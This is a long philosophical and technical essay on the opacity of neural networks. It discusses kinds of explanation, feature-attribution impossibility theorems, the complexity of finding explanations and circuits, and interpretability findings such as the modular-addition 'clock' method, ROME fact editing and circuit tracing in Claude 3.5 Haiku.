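*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises another distinction, drawn by the philosopher Boge, between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. In the signature office, the "how" is the series of small adjustments to one multiplier, and the "what" is the change in the rule from "at least one" to "exactly one". A person could follow every adjustment and miss the change in the rule, while someone else could work out the rule by testing the finished network without knowing how it was trained.

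Both halves of Boge's distinction concern the whole network, so they belong with transparency of principles. Doboszewski and Elder also describe Søgaard's version, which is closer to the applicant's question. It distinguishes not knowing why the training data produced particular weights from not knowing why the network gives a particular output for a particular input.

### Four combinations

A person can have either kind of transparency without the other, as four cases from lending show.

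**Both.** Suppose a lender publishes this formula and approves any loan that scores at least 15:

score = 10 + 2 × (years in current job) − 5 × (missed payments)

An applicant with four years in her job and one missed payment scores 10 + 8 − 5 = 13, so the lender refuses her. She knows how the lender treats everyone, and she can see exactly what counted for and against her.

**Principles only.** Another lender uses a deep network and publishes the weights, the training data and the code. The applicant, or an expert she hires, can reproduce the refusal exactly. They know how the engineers built the network and what loss it was trained to reduce, but they may have no idea what in her application led to the refusal.

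A third lender explains its decision but not its system. It uses the short formula but keeps it secret, and tells the applicant only that she would have got the loan with no missed payments. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations because a right to an account of a system's internal workings would face major legal and technical barriers. The applicant learns something true and useful about her own case, but almost nothing about how the lender treats other people.

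She also knows only part of her own case. One more year in the job would also have brought her score to 15, and the lender chose which change to mention. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, add that a counterfactual doesn't show why the lender judges people by these features. If postcodes are standing in for race, race won't appear in the explanation. An applicant might also learn that she would have got the loan if she had been of another race, and wrongly conclude that the model is unfair, when its designers had included race to make the predictions fairer.

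A fourth lender explains neither its system nor its decision and says only that "the system has decided", an example from Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025). Müller calls this shallow opacity if the lender could find out the reasons but won't share them, standard opacity if the lender's experts can't explain the output either, and deep opacity if no expert ever could. The applicant gets the same message in all three cases, so she can't tell which one applies.

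### What a reason needs besides the principles

Even a formula as short as the lender's doesn't explain a decision on its own, because it contains no facts about the applicant. To explain why the lender refused her, we also need the facts it used, namely four years and one missed payment. If the lender had recorded another customer's missed payment under her name, that error would be the most important part of the explanation, and she couldn't find it by studying the formula.

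Even with these facts, the reason the lender refused her depends on whom she is compared with. Suppose her neighbour has also spent four years in the same job but has missed no payments, and gets a loan with a score of 18. Compared with the neighbour, she was refused because she missed a payment. Her colleague has also missed one payment but has been in the job for six years, and gets a loan with a score of 17. Compared with the colleague, she was refused because she has been in her job for less time. Both reasons are true, and they come from the same calculation.

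A person who asks "why this?" usually means "why this and not that?", and the answer depends on what "that" is. Philosophers call such an answer a contrastive explanation. The formula contains no contrast, so the person asking has to supply one. When Holzinger's doctor asks "Why did the program diagnose cancer?", the doctor may mean "and not a harmless mole?" or "and not the other kind of cancer?", and different features of the image may matter to each question.

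Whoever explains a decision must also choose which facts to include. The applicant's score depends on the constant 10 and the threshold of 15 as much as on anything she did, but she would not want to hear about them. Someone comparing lenders might care mainly about those two numbers. Zhou and Danks argue in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* that people with different interests and goals need different types of intelligibility. For people affected by a decision, Selbst and Powles propose testing whether the information lets them do something, such as work out whether they have a discrimination claim. An explanation could fail that test and still be the right one for an engineer looking for a fault.

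Zerilli goes further and argues that an explanation can leave out nearly all of the mechanism and still be good enough to judge a decision by. People already accept such explanations of officials' decisions. A court reporter might say that a judge gave a light sentence because the judge believed the offender was sorry and hoped the offender could be rehabilitated. Zerilli would allow machines' decisions to be explained in the same way, using beliefs and goals as a convenient description of what they do, provided that the explanation tracks the system's behaviour. An explanation that fits one refusal but gives the wrong answer for similar applicants fails this condition, even if it sounds plausible.

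An applicant who supplies the facts, a contrast and an interest can explain the short formula's decision with simple arithmetic, but those three things may not be enough to explain a deep network's decision. She can change one input and run the network again, but what she learns may not hold for anyone else. In the lender's formula, everyone loses five points for a missed payment, whereas in the signature network, the effect of adding the second signature depends on whether the first is there. With thousands of inputs, the effect of each can depend on many others. If the inputs are pixels, a dermatologist is unlikely to recognise a list of the ones that made the difference as a reason.

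Under the less demanding deductive-nomological account of explanation, people explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the facts of the case. A network's weights, its input and the rules of arithmetic seem to be enough to deduce its output. Erasmus and colleagues argued in 2021 that this account and three others from the philosophy of science apply to networks as they would to any natural phenomenon. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that they are mistaken. Whether or not such a deduction counts as an explanation, its millions of steps prove that the output had to be what it was without identifying the facts that made the difference, which the applicant wanted to know.

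### Kroll's objection

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects the idea that any software is a complete black box. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough to use, so others can ask what they were trying to achieve, which alternatives they rejected and why. Others can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of systems that learn from data are generally hard to understand, but thinks that focusing on them is a mistake. He calls it malpractice when the people in charge can't say why their system is fit for its purpose.

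On this view, explaining each output is a poor use of effort. Kroll points out that nobody can easily say why an advertising system showed a particular person a particular advertisement, yet companies maintain such systems carefully because they can measure clicks and profits. He also worries that explanations can be "just-so" stories, since a system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as well as a right one.

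Kroll's best evidence is an audit of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that an arrested person will offend again. The auditors, from the news organisation ProPublica, found that the program wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. They didn't need to follow the program's calculations to find this, and nobody could have found it by explaining one person's score.

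Building on Kroll's approach, Loi and colleagues want organisations to publish the goal of a system, how the designers turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the system performs. They argue that if the goal and the performance are justifiable and the organisation applies the system consistently, each decision is justified, even though some will rest on wrong predictions. This is a serious answer to an applicant who asks whether it was fair to judge her by this system, but it doesn't tell her why the system refused her.

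Measuring results can also miss what a network has learned. In one of Kroll's examples, a lending model learns that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. Kroll says reviewers should reject this model, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. That is easy if "quality of clothing" is a labelled input, but if the input is a photograph, reviewers first have to discover that the network is using the clothes. Creel describes a real case in which Google researchers generated images to show what a network looked for in a dumbbell. The images contained forearms and biceps as well as weights, probably because the training photographs often showed someone lifting a dumbbell. Creel doubts that the engineers would have noticed this from the network's correct answers alone.

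A black arrestee with a high score also can't learn from an audit like ProPublica's whether his own score is one of the mistakes. Kroll does support checking individual cases, and cites American credit laws under which people can review decisions about them and have errors corrected. Such a review would catch a wrong fact, such as somebody else's arrest on the arrestee's record, but if all the facts are right, he still doesn't know why they produced a high score.

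## What can be proved about extracting explanations from a network's formula

Anyone who has all of a network's weights can prove things about it. The signature network is small enough to show how much such proofs can explain. When a form has both signatures (x1 = 1 and x2 = 1), the output is 0 and the office doesn't flag the form. If the applicant asks how each signature affected the decision, three standard methods give three different answers.

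### Three correct answers about one form

The gradient gives the slope of the output for each input, just as training uses the slope of the loss for each weight. Near this form, the sums inside both hidden units are positive, so the function max(0, z) leaves them unchanged:

output = (x1 + x2) − 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x1 − x2

The slope is therefore −1 for each input, which suggests that each signature counts against a flag.

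Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among its members. To use them here, we need a baseline form to compare this one with. We use the blank form, whose output is also 0. We add the signatures to it one at a time, record how much each addition changes the output, and average each signature's changes over every possible order.

| Order of adding | Change due to first signature | Change due to second signature |
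|---|---|---|
| First signature, then second | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Second signature, then first | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

By this method, neither signature gets any credit.

The counterfactual explanation is that the office would have flagged the form if either signature had been missing, because the output would then have been 1.

All three calculations are correct, but they use different comparisons. The gradient compares the form with others almost identical to it, which can't exist because a signature is either present or absent. It correctly predicts that removing one signature raises the output by 1, but it also predicts that removing both raises it to 2, when the real output is 0. The Shapley values divide up the difference in output between this form and the blank one, which is zero. If we use a form with only the first signature as the baseline, the values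 become 0 and −1. As with the lender's formula, the applicant has to choose the comparison.

Removing either signature would reverse the decision, but someone could easily take the two zeros to mean that the signatures made no difference. A network that outputs 0 for every form also has Shapley values of 0 and 0, so the values alone can't distinguish an office that checks signatures from one that ignores them.

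Such a mistake is harder to notice in a large network. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare a method's answer with. They suggest checking whether different methods agree in comparable contexts, but warn that all the methods may agree and be wrong. This can happen even in the signature example. Integrated gradients is a method that averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance the input moved. On the line from the blank form to the complete one, each slope is +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so the result is again 0 and 0. A user who took this agreement as confirmation that the signatures don't matter would be wrong.

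### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the trouble is not peculiar to tiny networks. Feature attributions give each input a share of the credit for an output, and the theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
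- **Linearity:** if the model only adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that calculates Shapley values with the training data as its baseline.

The theorem also makes assumptions about the inputs, the baseline and the model. The inputs must vary continuously near the case in question, so the signature network, whose inputs are zeros and ones, can only illustrate the result. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar proof to work for inputs that can take more than a few separate values. The baseline must include some values outside the small range that interests the user. The model must come from a class rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces, a condition that networks built from max(0, z) easily meet.

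Now suppose a user wants to know whether the output will rise or fall when one input goes up a little, and has only the attributions to go on. Call the user's chance of recognising a rising model the sensitivity and the chance of recognising a falling one the specificity, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so it already does as well as this limit allows.

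Suppose a lender's model scores people only on income. The baseline, an income of zero, scores 10, and an applicant who earns 40,000 scores 13. Completeness then forces the attribution for income to be 13 − 10 = 3. The attribution is 3 whether the score rises steadily with income, so that earning more would help her, or peaks at 30,000 and then declines, so that earning more would hurt her. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near a case and any attribution, some model has both. They change the model's output far from the case to produce the chosen attribution, which leaves its behaviour near the case unchanged.

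Researchers have drawn the inference that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

The theorem is about the worst-case model, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. The researchers who proved it tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded much to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, such as credit applications, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests counted each pixel as a feature, which seems harsh, because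 people usually want to know about a whole region of a picture. But the tabular results are hard to dismiss, and they matter more in practice than the theorem does.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input.

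For larger changes, the user can change the input and run the network again. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one pixel can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values have a 92% chance of catching a network that is this sensitive, with no false alarms. If ten pixels can all change at once, as in a watermark on an X-ray, getting above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and at that rate 20 pixels would need about 200 million.

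Another option is to give credit to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the signature network, we could give +1 to each signature and −2 to the pair. These add up to 0, but they explain the output much better than two zeros do. But 30 inputs can form more than a billion groups, so somebody still has to find the ones that matter.

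### How hard it is to find the best explanation

A cleverer search method might be much faster than trying every combination. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied whether such a method can exist for models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. They considered several things a person might want to know about a single answer.

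One kind of explanation is a counterfactual that flips the decision with the fewest changes to the case. Another is the smallest sufficient reason, the shortest list of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. For the form with both signatures, the signature network's shortest list contains both. If the office instead flagged any form with at least one signature, either signature alone would guarantee a flag.

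They compared decision diagrams, linear classifiers and multilayer networks. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, like a decision tree except that its branches can rejoin. The lender's short formula is a linear classifier, and the signature network is a multilayer network.

| Task | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that flips the answer | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
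| Check whether a given list of facts is sufficient | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the cases with certain facts that get a yes | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For example, doubling the size might multiply the number of steps by eight. With exponential growth, adding just one input can double the number of steps.

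NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if the solution was hard to find. For instance, a computer can check whether a set of changes flips a network's answer by running the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

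For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check. For example, one applicant who matches three facts and got the loan is enough to refute the claim that those facts guarantee a refusal. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because checking a proposed solution can require solving a coNP-complete problem. The #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which is probably harder than finding one.

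The first three tasks are easy for linear classifiers because each input has a separate effect. A computer can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the answer, then flip them in that order until the answer changes.

Sufficient reasons are hard to check in networks because a network's units can act as logic gates. The signature network's second hidden unit, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) computes "not". An engineer can combine such units to turn any logical formula into a network quickly. Consider the standard puzzle of deciding whether some combination of true and false inputs makes a formula true. We build the formula's network and run it on any combination. If the output is 1, the answer is yes. If the output is 0, we check whether an empty list of facts is a sufficient reason for it, meaning that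 the output is 0 whatever the inputs are. If so, the answer to the puzzle is no, and otherwise it is yes. A fast way to check sufficient reasons in every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly too.

These results support the common view that networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but simpler models can be hard to explain too. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which many people consider the standard example of a readable system. Whether a tree or a linear classifier is easier to explain depends on the kind of explanation. Barceló and colleagues also give some evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain. Under a further assumption, and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

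Proofs about extracting explanations don't measure how well people understand the explanations. A computer might quickly find a sufficient reason that lists 3,000 facts, but a list that long wouldn't help an applicant understand the decision.

### The cost of finding circuits

Researchers can also look for the parts of the network that produced its output, rather than the inputs that mattered. A circuit is a set of units that still gives the network's output after researchers switch off or freeze the rest.

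*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a small circuit of this kind is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every possible input. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest, or the method can be wrong on a few networks. The paper also strengthens the earlier result on sufficient reasons by showing that they are hard to find even in a network with a single hidden layer.

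An easier task is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which contains at least one essential unit but may also contain any number that do nothing useful. They show that a computer can find one quickly. Suppose that switching off every unit changes the output for some input. If we switch the units off one at a time, the output must first change at some step. The units still on just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit, because switching off the next one changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods succeed mainly at this easier task, which would explain why the resulting circuits often include unnecessary parts or stop matching the network on new inputs.

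A circuit can be larger than necessary even when removing any single part would break it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with three parts, in which the second and third cancel each other out. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the first part, which is sufficient by itself. A search that tests one part at a time would therefore stop with all three still in the circuit.

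### What newer proofs add, and what worst cases leave open

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found a setting in which explaining a whole model is computationally easier than explaining one decision. This reverses the expected order, which holds for Adolfi's circuits. Using a finite collection of recorded cases, they look for a list of features that is enough to fix a network's output with at least a chosen probability. The list must contain no feature that could be dropped, but it need not be the shortest possible. A fast method can find such a list for the model as a whole, but unless P = NP, no fast method exists for a single decision. This is discouraging for an applicant who wants to know why she was refused, since the general explanation is easier to compute but may not fit her case.

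Hadad and colleagues have more encouraging results, because they can prove that a circuit closely matches the full network across a continuous region of inputs. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, which doesn't show how it behaves on the inputs in between. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verification program to prove that, given the same input, the circuit's output never differs from the network's by more than a set amount anywhere in the region. On networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the usual sampling method took about a quarter of a second, but only 46.5% of its circuits stayed within the limit throughout the region. The new method took about 50 minutes per circuit, but all its circuits stayed within the limit, and they were only slightly larger (19 components on average, compared with 16). On handwritten digits, the new method raised the pass rate from 19.2%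 to 100%.

Researchers can prove things about what parts of a network do, at least for small networks and small regions. Hadad and colleagues say that current verification programs remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Their proofs show that a circuit is faithful, meaning it matches the network, but someone still has to work out what the circuit is doing.

The hardness results are about the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete and P ≠ NP, no fast method solves it for every network. The difficult networks may be ones that somebody built out of a logical puzzle, and training might seldom produce anything like them. That puzzle is also NP-complete, yet programs solve many practical examples of it reasonably well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit problems into that form to use these programs.

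They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods so often give conflicting or unfaithful results. This seems to me weak evidence that the problem itself is hard, since the methods may just be poor.

### Why theorems about average error don't give reasons

Learning theory does deal with typical cases, but mostly to establish how accurate a network will be. Suppose engineers test a finished network on 10,000 randomly chosen new cases and it gets 3% of them wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, allows them to be 95% confident that its error rate on all cases of the same kind is below 4.3%. Other theorems bound the error on new cases from the error on the training examples, or give conditions under which training will probably reach a low error.

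The proof of the test-set guarantee doesn't use the network's weights, so the guarantee would hold equally well for a dermatologist or a system that guessed at random. This makes it very useful for deciding whether to buy a system, but it can't explain why the system produced a particular output.

A low average error rate can also hide a rule that is always wrong about some people. Suppose two in every hundred forms carry both signatures, and the office mistakenly uses the network that flags forms with at least one signature. The network is wrong on 2% of all forms, but those include every form with both signatures.

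Knowing that training usually succeeds wouldn't help much either. Infinitely many sets of weights solve the signature problem, and a proof that training will probably find one of them doesn't describe the one it found. When a problem has more inputs, networks that fit the same training examples can follow different rules and disagree about a new case.

Theory also guides the field less than it guides physics. According to Nguyen, researchers tend to start from a result they can reproduce and explore from there, rather than make a prediction and test it.

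### The training process is only partly understood

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that the process by which training produces a network's weights is opaque too, which limits attempts to explain the network by its history instead. They call this learning opacity, which is close to what Boge means by opacity about how a network learns. It persists even when researchers have the code, the data, the settings and every intermediate value. For example, researchers are still trying to explain "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones.

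Stein and Raidl trace the problem to three features of training, one of which is sensitivity to the starting weights. In a 2010 study they cite, changing only the range of the random starting values altered the error on new examples by up to 12%. In another, from 2015, a network learned its task with one method of choosing the starting weights but failed with another. Experts often can't predict such effects and have to find good settings by trial and error.

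Another is feedback between the weights. The size of each weight's next step depends on the slope of the loss, which depends on all the other weights, and moving that weight changes the slopes for the others. In the signature network, we could follow one multiplier from −1 to −2 because everything else stayed fixed. When all the weights move at once, researchers can calculate every step but rarely find a short formula for where the steps lead.

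The remaining feature is sensitivity to the training data, including the order in which the network receives it. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, too slight for a person to see, reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

From this, Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because training without these features would be a different kind of learning. They add that, apart from building interpretable systems from the outset, attempts to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream". The first conclusion is plausible, but the second goes further than their argument supports. The three features mostly make training hard to predict, and people can often explain things they couldn't predict. Meteorologists may fail to forecast a storm a month ahead and still explain it well afterwards. Similarly, researchers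 can change parts of a finished network and measure the effects without knowing how training produced those parts.

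## What researchers have found inside trained networks

To answer Duede's doubts about reading a network part by part, researchers have to show that particular parts stand for particular things. They look for evidence of this by changing parts of the network and measuring the effect on the output. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out the steps it carries out. One of the field's clearest successes was with a network that could only do addition.

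### A network that adds by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Modulo 113, the count starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7.

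They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. This is the "grokking" that Stein and Raidl give as an example of learning opacity. Memorised answers would not have helped with new pairs, so the network must have learned some method. But anyone who had its weights, of which the layer sizes imply there were about 226,000, could have repeated every addition without discovering the method.

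The clue was that the weights leading from the inputs rose and fell in regular waves as the input number went from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, a standard technique for splitting a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, the input weights made real use of six, and later parts of the network relied on five. From there, they worked out the method:

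1. For each of the five frequencies, the network turns the number a into a point on a circle at the angle w·a. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The network does the same with b.
2. It combines the two points using the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine. This gives the point at the angle w(a + b), as if a clock hand had turned by one angle and then by the other. Going past a full circle takes care of starting again from 0.
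3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The sum 100 + 20 shows why relying on one frequency would be risky. With k = 14, the correct answer, 7, scores 1, but the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The score for 15 is −0.990 with k = 35. If all five frequencies count equally, 7 scores a total of 5, while 15 scores only about 1.4.

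Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a short formula using the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activity. When they replaced the activity of those units with the formulas, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, but removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. When they blocked the sine and cosine signals for all five, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

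Nanda and colleagues could also explain the sudden improvement. The method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, while the network still performed very poorly on new pairs. Accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers. They could not have predicted when this would happen, which fits the earlier point that people can often explain a training run they couldn't forecast.

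So a network can have parts that stand for something, and people can find them. But declarative knowledge is hard to find in this network. No part of it stores the fact that 100 + 20 is 7. Every sum uses the same five frequencies, so deleting a frequency couldn't remove that fact alone. Ramsey and colleagues' Network A is similar in this respect, since it stored sixteen sentences in shared weights. The addition network doesn't contain the four steps above as statements either. People wrote them after working out what the weights do.

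The network was also tiny, and analysing it took a lot of manual work. Knowing the task and that the network had a perfect test score would not have been enough to guess its method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some transformers learn modular addition by the "Clock" method described here and others by a different method, which they named "Pizza".

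### Finding and changing a fact

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which can be a word or part of one. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", it should predict "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores such facts.

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. The attention part moves information from one word to another. The other part, the MLP, is an ordinary set of hidden units that processes the information at each word. To see which of these matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing, which needs three runs:

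- They run the model normally and record all its internal activity.
- They run it again after adding random noise to the numbers that encode "Space Needle", which usually makes it lose the answer.
- They repeat the noisy run but restore one piece of the recorded activity. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that piece carried information the answer depended on.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity only in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Around that place, the MLP parts had a much larger effect (at most 6.6 points) than attention (1.6 points).

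Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts there. They treated one matrix of MLP weights, W, as a memory that turns a pattern for a subject, the key k, into a pattern for what the model knows about it, the value v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they calculated its key and searched for a value that would make the model answer "Paris". Then they changed the matrix so that

new W · k = v

while disturbing its response to other keys as little as possible. They named this method ROME.

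The researchers tested the editing method on 7,500 false facts, inserting each into a fresh copy of the model. After the edit, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases with reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose answer should have stayed the same, the old answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. Its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change.

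Nothing about Network A suggests that people could change one fact and barely affect similar ones, which would be a little like correcting one rule in MYCIN.

The resemblance is limited, though. The edit generally changes every number in a large matrix slightly, so no single weight or small group of weights can be identified as the fact about the Space Needle. The edit also works in only one direction. A sentence that starts with the Space Needle and ends with Seattle needs one edit, and a sentence with the reverse order needs another, whereas someone who read the fact in an encyclopedia could use it in either direction. What the model stores seems closer to a tendency to continue text in a certain way after a particular name than to an encyclopedia entry.

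### An edit can work where the fact isn't

Meng and colleagues were mistaken, or at least left a gap in their argument, when they took the success of their edits as support for their account of where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the connection between a fact's location and the success of edits one fact at a time. If causal tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, editing that layer should work better than editing another.

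"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) examined 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Causal tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, so edits did very slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

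Hase and colleagues tested ROME and three other editing methods, with several goals besides replacing a fact, such as erasing it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. ROME's high scores therefore don't seem to fully explain why tracing helped so little, though they left it little to predict for that method's standard edits, which averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

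They suggest that a transformer builds up information gradually from layer to layer, so a strong change in one layer can override what the others contribute. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", they write. Meng and colleagues had themselves guessed that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. The evidence comes from short English prompts and two fairly small models, so larger ones may behave differently. Even so, a successful edit is weak evidence about where a fact was stored, because edits to several different layers can have the same effect.

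According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), editing methods descended from ROME still depend on tracing to decide where facts are.

These two papers address different parts of the claim that a network's knowledge is not in separable pieces. The pieces are separable to the extent that people can change one association in a language model with only small effects on similar ones. But nobody has shown that each piece has its own place, and people can't read the pieces directly from the weights, even though they can edit them. The edits suggest that language models have something like the hidden code that worried Ramsey and colleagues.

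Even if Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are separable, someone still has to find out which of them he used.

### Tracing the steps behind one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find the steps behind single answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They could not find these steps by examining individual units, because a typical unit responds to several unrelated things. The model probably represents more concepts than it has units, so each unit has to help represent several concepts. This finding supports Duede's caution about treating individual units as meaningful.

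*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), describes a way around the problem. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates the MLP parts of the original using "features". Features are like artificial units, but only a few are active at once, and many respond to a single recognisable idea. Claude's replacement model had 30 million of them. The researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then draw a graph for a single prompt, showing which features strengthened which others and which ones led to the answer. They remove minor features and group related ones by hand. The graph also marks the activity that the replacement model failed to reproduce.

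All this describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues weaken or strengthen the activity in Claude itself that corresponds to a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Researchers asked Claude to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Their graph of the model's computation contained a group of features for Texas. The Dallas features activated this group, which then combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers weakened the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, Claude answered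 "Sacramento".

This is the kind of evidence that Duede asked for. It also answers one of Chalmers's worries, since the graph shows both which concepts are active and how they affect one another. But the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, and Claude used this shortcut and the two-step inference at the same time. If Clouseau worked like this, the answer to "was it the hotel or the train?" would be "both, to different degrees". Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths of this sort in almost every prompt they studied, so there may often be no simple reply when someone asks for *the* reason behind an answer.

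Claude adds 36 and 59 differently from the way children learn to. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, giving "near 92". Another uses only the last digits, and a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table turns a 6 and a 9 into "ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The same table entry was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of astronomical measurements, it helped Claude predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helped Claude predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, which is 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for two 9s, Claude predicted 1998 instead. A person reading Claude's answers would be unlikely to guess that both tasks use the same table entry.

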